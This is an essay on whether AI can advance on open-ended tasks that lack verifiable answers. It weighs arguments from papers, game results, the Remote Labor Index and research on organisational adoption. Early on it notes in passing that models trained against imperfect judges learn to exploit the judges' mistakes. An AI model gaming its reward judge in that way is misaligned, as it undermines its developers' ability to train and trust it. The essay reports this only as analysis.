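Progress in vision and manual skill is limited mainly by a lack of data. For research and judgement, the problem is that there is no reliable way to check the results, and the most general argument for a lasting limit starts from this problem. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The three still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society.

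The case for such a gap is strong. Where no program can check the result, developers have to train models against imperfect judges, whose mistakes the models learn to exploit. The true result often comes too late to be useful. AlphaGo Zero finished 4.9 million training games in three days, and each had a definite winner. A thousand research teams, each completing four projects a year, would need over 1,200 years to finish as many projects, and people would still disagree about which had succeeded.

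Epoch's tests fit this argument, and so does the rapid progress on tasks where winning is clearly defined. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Others expect training to spread to tasks without clear checks, and say it already has. Noam Brown of OpenAI argued this in 2025, citing Deep Research, the company's system for writing reports from online sources. He said reinforcement learning had produced a useful system even though no program can determine which of two reports is better. In the summer of 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad with proofs written in ordinary English. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, said this had required going beyond rewards that a program can verify.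 Proofs are still unusually easy to judge, however, because experts nearly always agree on whether one is correct.

One way to train without a conclusive check is to break a judgement into parts. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using another model to grade each answer against a list of specific criteria, such as whether it warned about a dangerous symptom. On a set of medical conversations, the trained model scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a single overall mark. Epoch's staff wrote similar lists to grade their own tasks, so anyone willing to do the same can at least partly check open-ended work. But a list covers only what its writer thought of, and the writer might well forget to check whether an answer mistakes a faulty setup for a discovery.

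The best evidence against a fixed barrier comes from paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Human judges count a project as automated only if a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the improvement came from better supporting software for the newer models.

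A rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months is hard to reconcile with the idea that current methods can't do open-ended work. But AI still failed to complete 84% of the projects, while the same generation of models was solving famous problems in mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues could be right that the gap between checkable tasks and open-ended work is growing, even if AI is getting better at both, since it could be improving faster on checkable tasks. The gap could start to shrink as scores on those tasks approach 100%, because they can't rise any further.

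Translation is the closest precedent, and it counts against a permanent barrier, because models learned to translate without a conclusive way to check the results. But research and design leave a much thinner record than the billions of sentences that translation programs could learn from. Published papers describe the experiments that worked but seldom the ones that researchers abandoned, or why. AI companies may be able to fill some of that gap by recording how people and their own agents work. The case for a lasting limit is therefore weaker for open-ended tasks in general than for those where good judgement leaves little record and takes years to show its value, such as choosing which question a laboratory should study next.

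### Ability and adoption

Kapoor and colleagues' main prediction is that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. A higher test score can't refute this, because the prediction is about society, not about what AI can do. A hospital may take years to adopt a program that already reads scans well, because it has to settle who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and replace old equipment. Conversely, an office can make heavy use of a model whose drafts aren't good enough to use as they are, as long as someone corrects them.

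People often cite slow adoption as evidence of weak ability, and sometimes they are right. Hong and colleagues argue that AI has affected the economy less than its benchmark scores would suggest because work that meets 65% of the requirements saves little time when a person still has to check all of it. They expect people to hand a task over once AI passes the full standard, as Epoch did with its basic charts. But Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, so it probably hands tasks over sooner than most. Even Ho, who gave dates for when AI would do several of his tasks, wrote that he did not expect to lose his job by early 2029.
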